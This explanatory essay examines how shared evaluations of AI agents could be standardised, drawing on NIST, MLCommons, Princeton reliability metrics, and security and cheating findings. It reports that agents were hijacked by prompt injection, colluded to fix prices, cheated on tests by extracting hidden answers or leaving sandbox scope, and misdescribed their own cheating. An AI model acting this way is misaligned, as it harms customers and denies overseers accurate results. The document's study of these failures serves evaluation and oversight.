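Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft gives too little weight to reliability and treats the number of attempts at each task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment recommends making repeated attempts a basic requirement, since measures of consistency such as pass^k depend on them. It also recommends that evaluators reword requests, simulate faults such as a booking system that times out, and ask the agent how confident it is.

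Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, with five attempts per task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only marginally. Those models are old now, so the gap may have narrowed. The researchers also checked transcripts from τ-bench's customer-service tasks against a list of rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which is directly relevant to the airlines. The final scores didn't show this, so the researchers want evaluators to release transcripts. Airlines couldn't release real customers' conversations, but they could release simulated ones.

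The Princeton team is recommending its own framework, and the trade-off NIST describes is real. An airline with a budget for 250 test conversations could try 250 different requests once each, which covers more of what customers ask for, or 50 requests five times each, which shows whether the agent answers consistently. For an agent that pays money without supervision, evaluators should probably measure consistency routinely, at least on the requests where a mistake would cost the most. The Network took a weaker position four months later. Its guide recommends several attempts per task but balances the number against the budget, much as NIST's draft does.

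Shared software makes a method easier to follow. Two examples are Inspect, which Chatrath and colleagues used for READY, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both send tasks to a model, handle errors, log what happens and include many public benchmarks. Evaluators who use either tool are less likely to introduce bugs, and others can rerun their tests more easily. But two airlines could both use Inspect and still choose different graders, numbers of attempts and definitions of a correct refund.

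Now suppose that the airlines also share a method. Each tests its agent on 400 requests that the engineers haven't seen, and counts a refund as right only if the agent checked the customer's identity. The first agent's score falls to 88%, while the second stays at 93%. The five-point gap is now unlikely to be due to chance, but the requests still differ, and the first airline may sell more complicated tickets. The third airline could roughly allow for this by comparing each agent's score with that of the airline's own staff on the same requests. If staff at the first airline got 85% right and staff at the second got 97%, the first agent might be the better buy.

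### Tasks, pass marks and testers

A standard could give every agent the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. NIST has started a similar programme for models, the AI Technology Evaluation, described in Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). The programme uses "blind" data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

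Firms often share tasks without sharing a method. Many developers have published τ-bench scores, but a score also depends on the harness and the number of attempts. The airlines in the example have agreed on a method, so they can test both agents on the same 400 requests to a fictional airline. The first agent gets 92% right and the second 91%. The five-point gap has shrunk to one point, which suggests that the first airline's customers do make harder requests. The third airline has no reason to prefer either agent on accuracy, and would still have to test whichever it chooses with its own refund policy.

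A standard could also set a shared pass mark, to establish whether a score of 92%, for example, is good enough. Aviation has such marks. Princeton University researchers note that an aircraft system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and that the target depends on how serious a failure would be. Most of the pass marks AI developers use are their own, and other sectors set theirs in different ways.

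A pass mark means little without a shared method for deciding whether an agent has reached it. Suppose the airlines agree on 90%. Both agents pass if only the score has to reach 90%, but if the lower end of the confidence interval has to reach it, as in Chatrath and colleagues' READY method, they fail, because the lower ends are about 89% and 88%. The airlines could also agree on a pass mark without sharing any tasks, for example by requiring each agent to make no more mistakes than the staff it replaces.

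Fifth, a standard could establish common rules on who may test, requiring competence, independence or both. NIST's CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. American and British government testers have also worked together, including on a joint exercise before a model's deployment. These arrangements establish who tests in particular cases, but not what other testers would need to do to qualify. ISED's principle that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest doesn't establish this either, since a tester with a serious conflict can disclose it and still test.

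If the first airline's builder tested its own agent and the second airline hired an outside firm, the third airline might reasonably trust the second's 91% more than the first's 92%. With a common rule on who runs the test, it could give both scores the same weight. Firms have found such a rule hard to agree on, partly because someone has to certify the auditors.

### CAISI's agent initiative

An official programme with "agent standards" in its name might be expected to cover most of this. CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. In NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the agency argues that companies will adopt agents slowly if they can't rely on them or connect them to one another's systems. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three pillars:

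1. Industry-led standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can turn into standards. It also works to keep the US in a leading position in international standards bodies.
2. Open protocols, the common rules by which agents and other software communicate. NIST looks for barriers to them, and the National Science Foundation pays for open-source development and security work.
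3. Research, chiefly on how an agent proves its identity and shows that it has permission to act. NIST also develops security evaluations, to inform the design of protocols and help consumers compare products.

Those security evaluations are the only tests that the three pillars mention. They could eventually give the airlines a common way to measure prompt injection, for example. Guidelines under the first pillar could also deal with testing, but most of what NIST has published on agents since February is about security and identity:

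- In May CAISI's staff summarised the responses to its request for information on agent security (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*).
- Also in May, a NIST official said that CAISI and NIST's cybersecurity team had begun work on "overlays", sets of security controls tailored to agents and other types of AI. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) gives the planned timing in its headline.
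- In October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued a series of NIST blog posts on how agents identify themselves and get authorisation.
- The same month, CAISI and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers.

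As of early December, NIST appears to have issued no guideline under the Initiative on testing whether an agent does its ordinary work correctly. The closest is the AI 800-2 draft, which CAISI published 18 days before the Initiative began. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced CAISI's newest draft on evaluation on 24 November. That draft is about measuring uplift and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

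The "SI" in these titles stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump told federal agencies in September to use instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The October practices define an "SI agent" much as CAISI defined an AI agent in January, but a company searching for US guidance on AI agents could easily miss them.

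The centre's priorities help explain the small share of work on everyday performance. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's evaluations concentrate on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Developers already test for these risks, which don't include everyday errors such as an agent mishandling a refund.

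Some organisations have asked for more. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of responses to CAISI's request, reports that Google wanted benchmarks designed for agents, which would be shared tasks. Princeton's researchers wanted common protocols for measuring reliability, and argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. CAISI also planned listening sessions from April on what holds back adoption in particular sectors, with a focus on agents, where deployers could ask directly for help with acceptance tests.

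## What properties a shared test would measure

MLCommons, an industry consortium, has gone further than CAISI towards a shared test of ordinary work. In May 2025, it and four partners held a summit on agent reliability, which 34 organisations attended. MLCommons (2025) then announced that 23 contributors would develop an open evaluation standard. The contributors include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sellers of business software such as Salesforce and ServiceNow, and several specialist testing firms.

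*Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani et al., 2025) is the consortium's most detailed proposal so far. It describes a series of levels that an agent climbs by meeting reliability thresholds for one kind of task, so the same agent could be near the top for cancelling flights and at the bottom for selling cars. The ladder is meant for finished products, including the harness. This suits the airline better than a model's score, because the airline is buying the builder's whole agent.

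A revised file from February 2026 has the same version number and more authors, including people from Intel and Meta. No author lists Anthropic, OpenAI, an airline or a bank as an affiliation. The two developers' names on the 2025 announcement are therefore weak evidence that they would accept this particular test.

### The levels and their order

McGregor and colleagues illustrate most of the levels with an airline's booking agent:

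| Level | What a test would establish | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| R0: Research grade | There is early evidence that the agent may be able to do the task | It scores poorly on academic airline benchmarks |
| R1: Capable | It does the task correctly in usual circumstances | A customer asks for London Heathrow and gets a ticket to Paris |
| R2: Bounded | It keeps to its supported tasks | It tries to book concert tickets |
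| R3a: Confidential | It protects private data | A man asks to fly with his ex-girlfriend, and it books him on her flight |
| R3b: Controlled | It consults the user and gets consent for important actions | It charges a stored card without asking |
| R3c: Robust | It copes with unusual requests, faults and ambiguity | It retries a failed payment so often that the airline can no longer take cards |
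| R4: Secure | It resists attack and misuse | A customer talks it into issuing a first-class ticket for $1 |
| R5: Reliable | It behaves consistently and helpfully | It upgrades men four times as often as women |

R0 uses research benchmarks, which people build to study or improve models. From R1 upwards, MLCommons and its partners would build "product benchmarks" to inform decisions about real use. These need better coverage, protection against cheating and regular maintenance.

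A shared test would first measure capability, because few people care whether a flight-booking agent keeps secrets if it can't book flights. It would then measure whether the agent refuses tasks outside its boundaries, because a claim of reliability only makes sense for a defined set of tasks. Boundaries also reduce the amount of testing needed. If an agent refuses everything except flight bookings, testers don't have to check how well it sells concert tickets.

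Testers can measure confidentiality, control and robustness in parallel. A deployer can often work around a weakness in one of them. An airline whose agent leaks data could keep it away from passenger records and still use it to answer questions about baggage. Security is tested later, partly because an agent that leaks data by accident is unlikely to protect it from a determined attacker. Security tests also commonly try to cause the failures defined at the lower levels, so they can build on the earlier work. R5 covers the remaining properties, such as honest explanations and predictable behaviour.

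The order also saves money. Businesses might give agents thousands of tasks, and testing every agent for every property on each task would take immense effort. McGregor and colleagues would therefore build the benchmark for a level only once some agent seems to have reached the level below, and would test an agent at a higher level only after it had passed the lower ones.

MLCommons shows how this would work with invented scores for agents that order stock for a small shop. InventoryAI scores 95% on the research benchmark but only 54% at R1, because its builder tuned it to that benchmark. The results table marks it "not eligible" from R2 upwards. A better product, BodegaBot, scores 90% for capability and 95% for keeping to its task, but 23% for robustness, so nobody tests its security.

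This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but "not eligible" is easy to misread. It means that the test was not run. An airline under pressure to cut costs might launch an agent that failed at R1, without evidence about whether a customer could talk it into giving a refund. Weak agents can do as much damage as strong ones if they have the same permissions. A short security check at R1 would cost little compared with a full benchmark and would give some warning to buyers who don't wait for the higher levels.

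The thresholds are also missing. In the shop example, an agent that scores 90% passes R1 and one that scores 54% doesn't, while in a mock test result for the airline agent, 99.9% of customers book successfully. Over 1,000 bookings, a 90% success rate would mean 100 failures, and a 99.9% rate would mean one.

### A filter before the acceptance test

McGregor and colleagues want the shared test to reduce the number of agents that a deployer has to test. The deployer would still run its own acceptance tests, but it could limit them to a few strong candidates and concentrate on the risks specific to its business.

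Suppose the airline is considering 12 agents, and a proper acceptance test would cost $40,000 per agent. Testing all 12 would cost $480,000. If shared results rule out nine, testing the other three would cost $120,000, and the airline could afford larger samples for each. It would still have to connect those three to its booking system and decide how much human review to buy, perhaps with a method like READY.

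The results could also show the airline what to test first. In another invented example, an agent called CarLogic negotiates car sales online. It is capable, bounded and controlled, but has mixed results for robustness and confidentiality. A dealer who read these results would know that the agent handles most negotiations but may reveal the lowest price the dealer would accept. Some dealers might run a trial anyway, and they would know which conversations to test first.

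A filter can also exclude suitable agents, and the airline would probably never find out, since it wouldn't test them. This is more likely if the results combine different kinds of work. McGregor and colleagues arrange tasks in a hierarchy, from a broad type such as customer-service chat, through an area such as airlines, to single user tasks and then test cases. Their sample user tasks for airlines are booking, rebooking, cancelling and changing passenger details. An agent that is poor at rebooking but excellent at cancellations might suit a refund desk well, so the airline would want a result for each user task. Someone would also have to add refunds, which the sample tasks don't include separately.

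### The first results

For version 0.1, McGregor and colleagues used existing research benchmarks to decide which tasks deserved a product benchmark:

| Task | Evidence | Conclusion in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline booking | Succeeding four times in a row on τ-bench's airline tasks | Not ready |
| Retail orders | The same measure on its retail tasks | Not ready |
| Mobile phone support | The same measure on telecom tasks from a later version, τ²-bench | Not ready; a failure in four attempts was still too likely |
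| Running a vending machine | Profit in Vending-Bench, as a share of $10,000 | Possibly ready; needs a closer look |

Earning $10,000 in the vending test would be a modest result. In the current version, an agent runs a simulated business for a year, buying stock, setting prices and dealing with unreliable suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an estimate from Andon Labs, the test's creator, that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, more than six times as much. McGregor and colleagues call the $10,000 figure arbitrary and use it only to show when a task merits more study. The main score is also an average of five runs, which can hide a very bad one, and agents' results in the original version varied enormously from run to run.

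They knew of no rigorously defined benchmark, for any task, that would meet MLCommons' integrity requirements for any level above research grade. So no real product could be placed at R1 or higher, and all the scores at those levels belonged to fictional agents.

### Why failing is stronger evidence than passing

McGregor and colleagues argue that research benchmarks can show that agents lack an ability, but not that they have it. If no agent can solve the airline tasks in τ-bench, no agent can handle airline bookings in general, since real customers are at least as difficult. But an agent that solves the tasks may have exploited some feature of the benchmark that real bookings lack.

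According to *TAU-bench Airline*, a results page from Princeton, the university removed one agent's scores on 8 December 2025 because the agent's harness contained examples from the test set. The agent had, in effect, seen some of the answers. Its scores had been public until then, and a buyer would have had no reason to doubt them.

A made-up example shows how large the asymmetry can be. Suppose 100 agents take a benchmark, and 50 of them can do the job. Of those 50, 48 pass. Of the 50 that can't do the job, 20 also pass, through leaked answers or loopholes. Only 2 of the 32 agents that fail are capable, or about 6%, compared with 48 of the 68 that pass, or about 71%. The airline could safely drop the agents that failed, but nearly three in ten of those that passed couldn't do the job.

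But this argument assumes that the benchmark's answers are correct, and almost half of the original airline tasks in τ-bench were faulty. If wrong answer keys mean that only 30 of the 50 capable agents pass, then 20 of the 50 agents that fail, or 40%, can do the job, so failing is poor evidence too. When *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* dropped the faulty tasks and kept the 26 sound ones, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents it tested. The finding that airline agents weren't ready in December 2025 may therefore partly reflect bad tasks.

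R1 is meant to solve the problem by rechecking the research result with a better-protected test. MLCommons would have to build that test only for tasks where the research benchmarks no longer rule out every agent.

### What has changed since December 2025

McGregor and colleagues expected agents to cross the threshold before long, and agents probably have for phone support. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that tracks published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. If these are single-attempt success rates and attempts are independent, Opus 4.6 would succeed four times in a row on at least 97% of tasks on average (0.993⁴ ≈ 0.972). The reason McGregor and colleagues gave for holding phone support back therefore probably no longer applies.

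Results on airline and retail tasks are less clear. Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, writes that leading models routinely exceed 80% on single attempts in both areas. A model that averages 80% could succeed four times in a row on as few as 41% of tasks, if its failures are spread evenly, or as many as 80%, if it always fails the same tasks. Sierra has also corrected many of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, so part of any improvement over older scores may come from the corrections.

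Sierra has also added harder tasks that require the agent to find information in a collection of documents. GPT-5.5 led, completing 37.4% of them on a single attempt and 20.6% four times in a row. When Sierra introduced the tasks, the best model completed 9.3% four times in a row. Giving the agent the relevant documents directly raised the best score in those original tests to only about 40%, so finding the right document wasn't the main obstacle. Stronger models than GPT-5.5 are now on sale and may do better. Still, a refund desk also works from a manual, and an agent that does well with τ-bench's short airline policy could struggle with a long one.

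Despite the higher scores, MLCommons appears to have published no later version of the ladder and no product benchmark for any of the four tasks by early December 2026. Its new agentic benchmark, from July, measures how efficiently computing systems run agents' workloads (Xu, 2026, *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark*). A system can run agents efficiently even if they make errors, such as refunding the wrong customer.

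### Measuring reliability

The upper half of the ladder has few measurements for its principles. It has 15 principles from R1 to R5, and McGregor and colleagues knew of no benchmark for ten of them, including four at R5.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* fills some of the gaps. Its Princeton researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power and the car industry treat reliability, and derived 12 metrics in four groups. They all run from 0 to 1, with higher scores better:

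| Group | What the metrics cover | Nearest part of the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four) | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and cost | R5 |
| Robustness (three) | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | R3c |
| Predictability (three) | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success | R3c, on handling uncertainty |
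| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | Several levels, depending on the rule |

The ladder's terms match the Princeton researchers' terms only loosely. On the ladder, a "predictable" agent acts the same way when nothing relevant has changed. The Princeton researchers call this consistency, and they use "predictability" to mean knowing when the agent is likely to fail.

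**Outcome consistency.** Testers run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, *p*. The score is

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. A task the agent fails every time also scores 1, because the metric is meant to measure consistency separately from skill. The pass^k metric, by contrast, rewards only success.

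With only five runs, however, an agent that succeeds half the time at random will score 0.2 on average instead of the 0 it should score, because chance makes the runs look more alike than they are. Two firms that used different numbers of runs could therefore get different scores for equally erratic agents. Readers also found that an early draft stated the formula incorrectly. A shared standard would have to specify the number of runs and the version of the formula.

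**Prompt robustness.** The same agent tries the tasks in their original wording and again in paraphrases with the same meaning. The score is

R = accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on the original wording

with a maximum of 1. If an agent gets 90% of refunds right when customers write "I want to cancel my booking" and 81% when they write "please get rid of my flight", it scores 0.9. An agent that gets 40% right both times scores 1, so a buyer should never read this number without the accuracy beside it.

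**The Brier score.** After each task the agent states its confidence, *c*, between 0 and 1. The outcome, *y*, is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is

P = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that is 90% confident adds 0.99 to the average when it is right and 0.19 when it is wrong, so confident errors lower the score sharply. The score combines two abilities that the other predictability metrics measure separately. Calibration means the agent is right about 80% of the time when it says 80%. Discrimination means it gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always says 80% is perfectly calibrated, but the airline can't use its confidence to choose which refunds to check.

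**Safety.** An AI model reads the full record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity. A breach counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on its severity. The score is

S = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average severity of those breaches)

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds and breaks a rule in 20. Ten breaches are minor, eight are moderate and two expose other passengers' data. The average severity is 0.425, and the score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.425, or about 0.99. The two data leaks barely affect the score. For this reason, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a limit that an agent must not cross. Reading the list of serious breaches would serve an airline even better.

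The overall score is the average of the other three groups' scores. The researchers calculated it for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used τ-bench's 26 sound airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and work with files. Each model attempted every task five times. Further runs used paraphrased instructions, altered data formats, and tools with a 20% chance of failing.

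Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The models coped well when a tool failed, but merely rewording the request made many of them do worse. From run to run, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to do a task. Calibration improved noticeably, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which presents the team's results online, warns that better calibration doesn't guarantee that an agent can identify its own failures.

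Part of the slow progress comes from how the researchers built the overall score. Robustness makes up a third of it, and that third had little room to rise because most models were already close to the maximum for tool faults and changed formats. The problem is easier to see in consistency. *Agent*, the team's results page for GPT-5.5, gives consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84 on the two benchmarks, compared with robustness scores of 0.95 and 0.97.

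The metrics also depend on accuracy more than the researchers suggest. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence gets a Brier score of about 0.95, while one that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence gets 0.75. Outcome consistency must also approach 1 as accuracy approaches 100%. Separate reliability scores still matter for now because many agents succeed on 80% or 90% of tasks, and at that level it makes a great difference whether the failures are always the same ones. Better models may eventually make these scores unnecessary.

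The results have other limits. The team used one harness for each benchmark, and the newest models it tested are a generation behind. It also did not test how agents respond to attacks, so an agent could score well on all 12 metrics and still obey instructions hidden in a complaint letter.

### Measuring security

CAISI has tested this kind of attack, prompt injection, which it usually calls agent hijacking. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported the first results in January 2025, for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that is now long out of date. The results still show how much a security score depends on the test. The strongest previously known attack succeeded 11% of the time, and an airline that saw only that figure would have thought the agent fairly safe. After CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks for that model, the strongest succeeded 81%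 of the time on tasks the testers had held back.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. On five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. So the average must have combined some tasks that the agent nearly always refused with others it usually carried out. CAISI recommends reporting each harmful task separately, because sending a harmless email to a stranger and leaking a customer database shouldn't count equally.

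An attacker needs to succeed only once, so pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, measures an attacker's chances. It doesn't measure whether an agent is reliable enough for an airline's customers, who need it to work every time. A shared test should therefore report security over many attempts, even if it reports correctness over only a few.

CAISI also helped to analyse a public competition, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to hijack 13 leading models as they used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts, and every model was hijacked at least once. CAISI published the main findings in 2026 in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

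If R4 required an agent to resist every attack, none of these models could have supported an R4 product without further protection. But the models differed sharply in how often attacks worked, and the more capable ones weren't always more secure. A high score at R1 therefore can't replace a test at R4. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. The most useful attacks to collect for a shared test are therefore those that beat the most robust models. A test built from attacks on less robust models would make the more robust ones look safer than they are.

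McGregor and colleagues require only that attacking the agent cost the attacker more than the alternatives, which is more realistic than requiring perfect resistance. Suppose each attempt costs a fraudster 10 cents and one in 1,000 succeeds. A successful attack then costs about $100, so the fraud is profitable if the agent can refund $300. If only one in 10,000 succeeds, the cost rises to $1,000 and the fraud loses money. The airline could get the same protection by lowering the refund limit or blocking customers after a few suspicious messages.

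A shared test could measure how many attempts an attack takes to succeed, but it couldn't certify an agent as secure for every buyer, because an agent that is secure enough to handle $300 refunds may not be secure enough to handle $30,000 bank transfers.

### What the ladder leaves out

The principles apply to one agent dealing with one user. They don't cover interactions between agents, which have already raised concerns in the vending-machine test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email one another. The models began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

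An ordinary Vending-Bench run would probably not reveal price-fixing, because the agent has no rivals to make a deal with. Even if it did have rivals, the score is the money an agent has at the end, so successful price-fixing would look like good management. Agents that adjust fares or fees for two airlines could also fix prices, even if both had passed every level. A test for price-fixing would need several agents from different builders in one environment, and a grader who checked their messages as well as their profits.

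R4 also leaves out dangerous capabilities. It has a principle called "prevent dual-use", but the example is a customer who asks for refundable tickets every day of the year and cancels each one just before the deadline, to keep a permanent cheap reservation. McGregor and colleagues don't propose testing whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. That choice is defensible because developers already test for this, but a buyer shouldn't take R4 as a sign that the model is safe in that respect.

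The ladder also has no test of whether an agent pursues goals of its own. CAISI's request for information on agent security in the Federal Register (2026) mentions models that pursue misaligned objectives or satisfy the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. A refund agent whose builder rewards it for closing cases quickly might learn to discourage valid claims, and it could do so consistently, within its boundaries and without any attacker. R5 comes close to covering this because it requires an agent to serve its declared interests without reading them too literally, but McGregor and colleagues knew of no benchmark for that either.

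The most awkward question for a customer-service test is whose interests the agent serves. Version 0.1 covers "deployer agents", which side with the organisation that runs them when its interests conflict with the customer's. "User agents", which side with the person using them, are to follow. In one example at R5, a customer would accept a basic economy ticket but is willing to pay for a premium one. The airline's agent passes if it sells the premium ticket and fails if it sells the basic one.

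Most airlines would want that, and many shop assistants do the same. McGregor and colleagues add that a deployer's long-term interests would tend to exclude actions its customers object to. Refunds are a harder case. If a flight is cancelled and the passenger is entitled to cash but would settle for a voucher, an agent that offers only the voucher has arguably served the airline and might pass under the same rule.

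The level for control has a related ambiguity. Its definition lets the user veto the agent's actions, and for a refund agent the user is the customer. But in the car-sales example, an agent counts as controlled because the dealership's manager must approve every deal. The airline needs both kinds of control and should test them separately. A customer must be able to stop the agent from cancelling the wrong flight, and a supervisor must be able to stop it from paying a customer's fraudulent claim.

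## Keeping a shared test valid

A shared test that measures the right properties when it first appears can measure the wrong ones a year later. By then developers may have trained on its tasks, agents may have found shortcuts to passing, models may recognise the test, and the agents that were tested may no longer be on sale. An airline comparing builders would see that scores had risen but would not see these problems.

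### Leaked tasks

Foundation models train on enormous amounts of web text, so a public task and its answer can end up in the training data by accident. A builder can also tune an agent to the tasks on purpose, and an agent with web access can look up the answer during the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists internet searches for solutions among the common ways models tried to get round AISI's tests.

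The agent whose τ-bench scores Princeton removed in December 2025 had test examples in its harness, so the leak affected only one product. A leak into a foundation model reaches every product built on it. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional model whose developer trained it on a benchmark for running a small shop. A builder who uses that model can get an inflated score without ever having seen the benchmark.

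New tasks can expose a leak. Suppose an agent scores 96% on 400 public refund tasks and 88% on 400 new ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the new tasks might be harder. Testers can check by running an older model, whose training ended before the public tasks appeared, on both sets. If its two scores are about the same, the newer agent's eight-point gap probably comes from leakage or tuning.

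Keeping the tasks secret from the start would prevent most of this, but then outsiders couldn't check them. Princeton could list faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because the tasks were public. If they had been secret, airlines might still be rejecting good agents because a faulty answer key marked them wrong.

One compromise is to publish part of the test. McGregor and colleagues would publish the kinds of work and detailed descriptions of what users want, but keep the test cases from developers except for purposes such as debugging a connection. They might also hide whole areas of work when testing agents sold as general-purpose. A developer who knows only that the test covers customer service can't prepare for airlines in particular, so a good score supports a broader claim. An airline buying a refund agent doesn't need that extra secrecy, because it wants the builder to prepare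 for refunds.

Another approach is to replace tasks regularly, as MLCommons plans to do for its ladder, and publish the old ones. If a test has 400 secret tasks and its owner retires 100 a year, outsiders can check those 100 for mistakes. Finding ten bad tasks would suggest that between 6% and 17% of the whole set is faulty, and buyers could discount past scores accordingly. Scores on the 300 tasks that stay in use can be compared from one year to the next.

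Renewing a shared test can make it less valid if the new tasks are chosen mainly for difficulty. El Filali and Bedar relay advice from Ofir Press, a creator of the software benchmark SWE-bench, that the best models should initially score 0.1% to 10% on a new benchmark, to leave room for improvement. That suits research, but a refund test should be about as hard as real refund work, even if most agents eventually pass it. A set of increasingly strange cases would rank agents by skills they rarely need when handling refunds.

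A third option is for a trusted holder, such as a government institute or an industry consortium, to run the test itself and release only the results. Tasks can still leak, because a closed model usually runs on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, and the tasks pass through those servers during the test. The holder needs a contract that forbids anyone to keep the tasks or train on them. Builders can also tune to tasks they have never seen by submitting many versions and advertising the best score. If 20 equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top score will be nearly three points too high on average. The holder should therefore limit submissions and publish how many each builder made.

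These options work better together. For a test of refund agents, the holder could publish the grading rules and a sample of tasks, keep the other tasks private, let a few outside experts inspect them in confidence, and release them when the test is retired. Outsiders would still find some mistakes late, but that seems better than a public test that soon measures little except preparation for it.

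### Shortcuts to a pass

In June 2026 the evaluator METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on a set of software tasks, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness, though it thinks the harness's instructions can also affect the rate.

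Two firms could publish very different scores from identical results if they count cheating differently. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. Without cheating, it succeeds in 60 and fails in 25, and it succeeds in the other 15 by cheating. It scores 75% if the tester counts those 15 as successes, 60% if the tester counts them as failures, and 71% if the tester leaves them out.

How a test should score cheating depends on its purpose. An airline can't use a refund that its agent reached by a forbidden route, so a test of a refund agent should count cheating as failure. But a developer who applies that rule when testing for dangerous cyber abilities could underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. A shared standard should set the rule for each purpose and require testers to report the number of cheating attempts separately.

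Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol also try to cheat. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment while staying within a defined scope. Every model in the analysis sometimes went outside that scope or broke an explicit rule. AISI calls this "cheating", but doesn't necessarily mean that the model intended to deceive. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a lot.

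Faulty tasks may make the problem worse. AISI had misconfigured one task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to get around the obstacle and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, but it did no damage.

At a refund desk, for example, a grader might check only whether the booking database shows a refund as paid. An agent with permission to edit that field could then pass without sending any money. The grader should check the payment system too.

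Asking the agent what it did is a poor way to find out whether it cheated. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models said it was wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming the runs of Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating and suspecting bugs in the grader, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had described by enough to change what the solution did.

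To catch cheating, AISI manually reads transcripts for every capability result it publishes and has a second AI model review the agent's reasoning and actions. It estimated how many cases this monitor misses by testing it on cheating that people had already found, and it still treats the monitor's counts as minimums. Manual reading is slow, which could become a serious problem for a shared test that has to cover hundreds of products.

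A grader can also reject a good solution, as when one failed Claude Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking task for using a loophole that helped the customer. Loopholes like this are easy to write by accident. A policy might forbid changes to the cheapest tickets but let the customer pay to upgrade to a ticket that can be changed.

One airline might welcome an agent that suggested this, while another might see it as a way around a rule it cares about. Since a shared test can't settle that for both airlines, its designers could accept either outcome or rewrite the policy to allow only one. Each airline could then test for its own preference.

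Some wrong failures happen simply because a task leaves out information that the grader requires. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a missing file location, which the agent has to guess. Before a task enters a shared test, two people who haven't seen the answer key should try to solve it using only the agent's instructions. Builders should also be able to appeal. If an appeal succeeds, the holder can correct the key and regrade every agent's saved runs, including those of builders who didn't appeal.

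### When the tested agent has changed

A test score applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Sandbox violations dropped sharply between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, which shows how much behaviour can change within one model family, and they could rise again in the next version.

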